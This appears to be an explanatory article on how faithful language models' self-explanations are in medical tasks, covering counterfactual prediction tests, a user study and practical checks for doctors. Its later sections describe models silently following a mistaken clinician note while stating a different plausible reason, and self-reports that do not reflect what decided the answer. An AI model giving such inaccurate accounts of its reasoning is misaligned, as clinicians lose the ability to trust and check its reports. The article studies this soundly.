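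For most datasets, the changed question was another real record that differed in at most two features, which avoids medically impossible patients. Five other language models predicted the answer, with and without the original explanation. The researchers reported the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

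Normalised gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so an increase from 80% to 86% is a normalised gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points. The average normalised gain was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of this gain came from the model's own account of itself by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gains fell from 30–36% to 28–33%, so another model could have supplied about nine-tenths of the benefit. The models' own explanations were still consistently better, which the researchers take as evidence of some self-knowledge.

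Some explanations made prediction worse. For 6% to 8% of the changed questions put to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In the breast-cancer data, across all the models, these unanimous errors were 1.8 times as likely when the change involved radiation therapy.

People may benefit less from these explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is a difference of about 14 answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On the same kind of task, explanations raised language models' accuracy by about 15 or 30 percentage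 points, depending on the model. The models' guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

A doctor might do better than these volunteers on medical questions, but the five physicians in the study by Afolabi and colleagues only rated answers. They judged the three models' answers to 30 patients' questions from an online forum for accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, urgency and possible harm. They rated ChatGPT-5 highest on most of these and flagged almost no invented facts. Ten lay people rated all three models about equally well. The physicians' ratings are useful evidence about the quality of the advice, but they don't show whether a physician could predict what a model would do if the patient's details changed.

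### How far the results apply to current models

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, so a score for GPT-3.5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't be applied to a newer model. The newest model in these medical hint tests is GPT-5.4, and the newest in the prediction tests are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Neither set of tests includes GPT-6 Astra, which Liu and Yang used to look for planted flaws in stroke models.

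The hint tests and the prediction tests also measure different things. A model can follow a clinician's mistaken note without mentioning it and still give explanations that help predict its answers about ordinary patients. The hint tests matter most to a hospital when its records contain many old opinions, while the prediction tests are more relevant when the input is a short list of measurements.

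### What a doctor can check in the text

A doctor who reads the paracetamol explanation can look up the laboratory result and confirm that the eGFR is 28. She knows that ibuprofen can harm failing kidneys, and she can see that the recommendation follows from these two facts. This check can catch an invented result, a misread chart or unsound medical reasoning. It would have caught the explanation that described acute mountain sickness when the question was about the chronic form.

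All three points can be correct even if the old note decided the answer. This patient would come to no harm, since paracetamol is a sensible choice for her. But another patient's record might contain a note recommending the wrong drug, and the model might follow it and give a different reason that also sounds sensible. The doctor can reduce this risk by checking the record for anything that recommends the same answer but is missing from the explanation. Asking the model whether it used the note would not solve the problem, because its reply could also fail to reflect what decided the answer.

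To find out what drove the answer, someone has to change the record and ask the model again. If the model still recommends paracetamol when the note is removed, but switches to ibuprofen when the eGFR is also changed to 95, the result supports the stated reason. Each version of the record needs several runs because the answers can vary. A doctor on a ward will rarely have time for this, but a hospital could test a few hundred records before anyone uses the model, and ask doctors to choose which changes ought to alter the answer.
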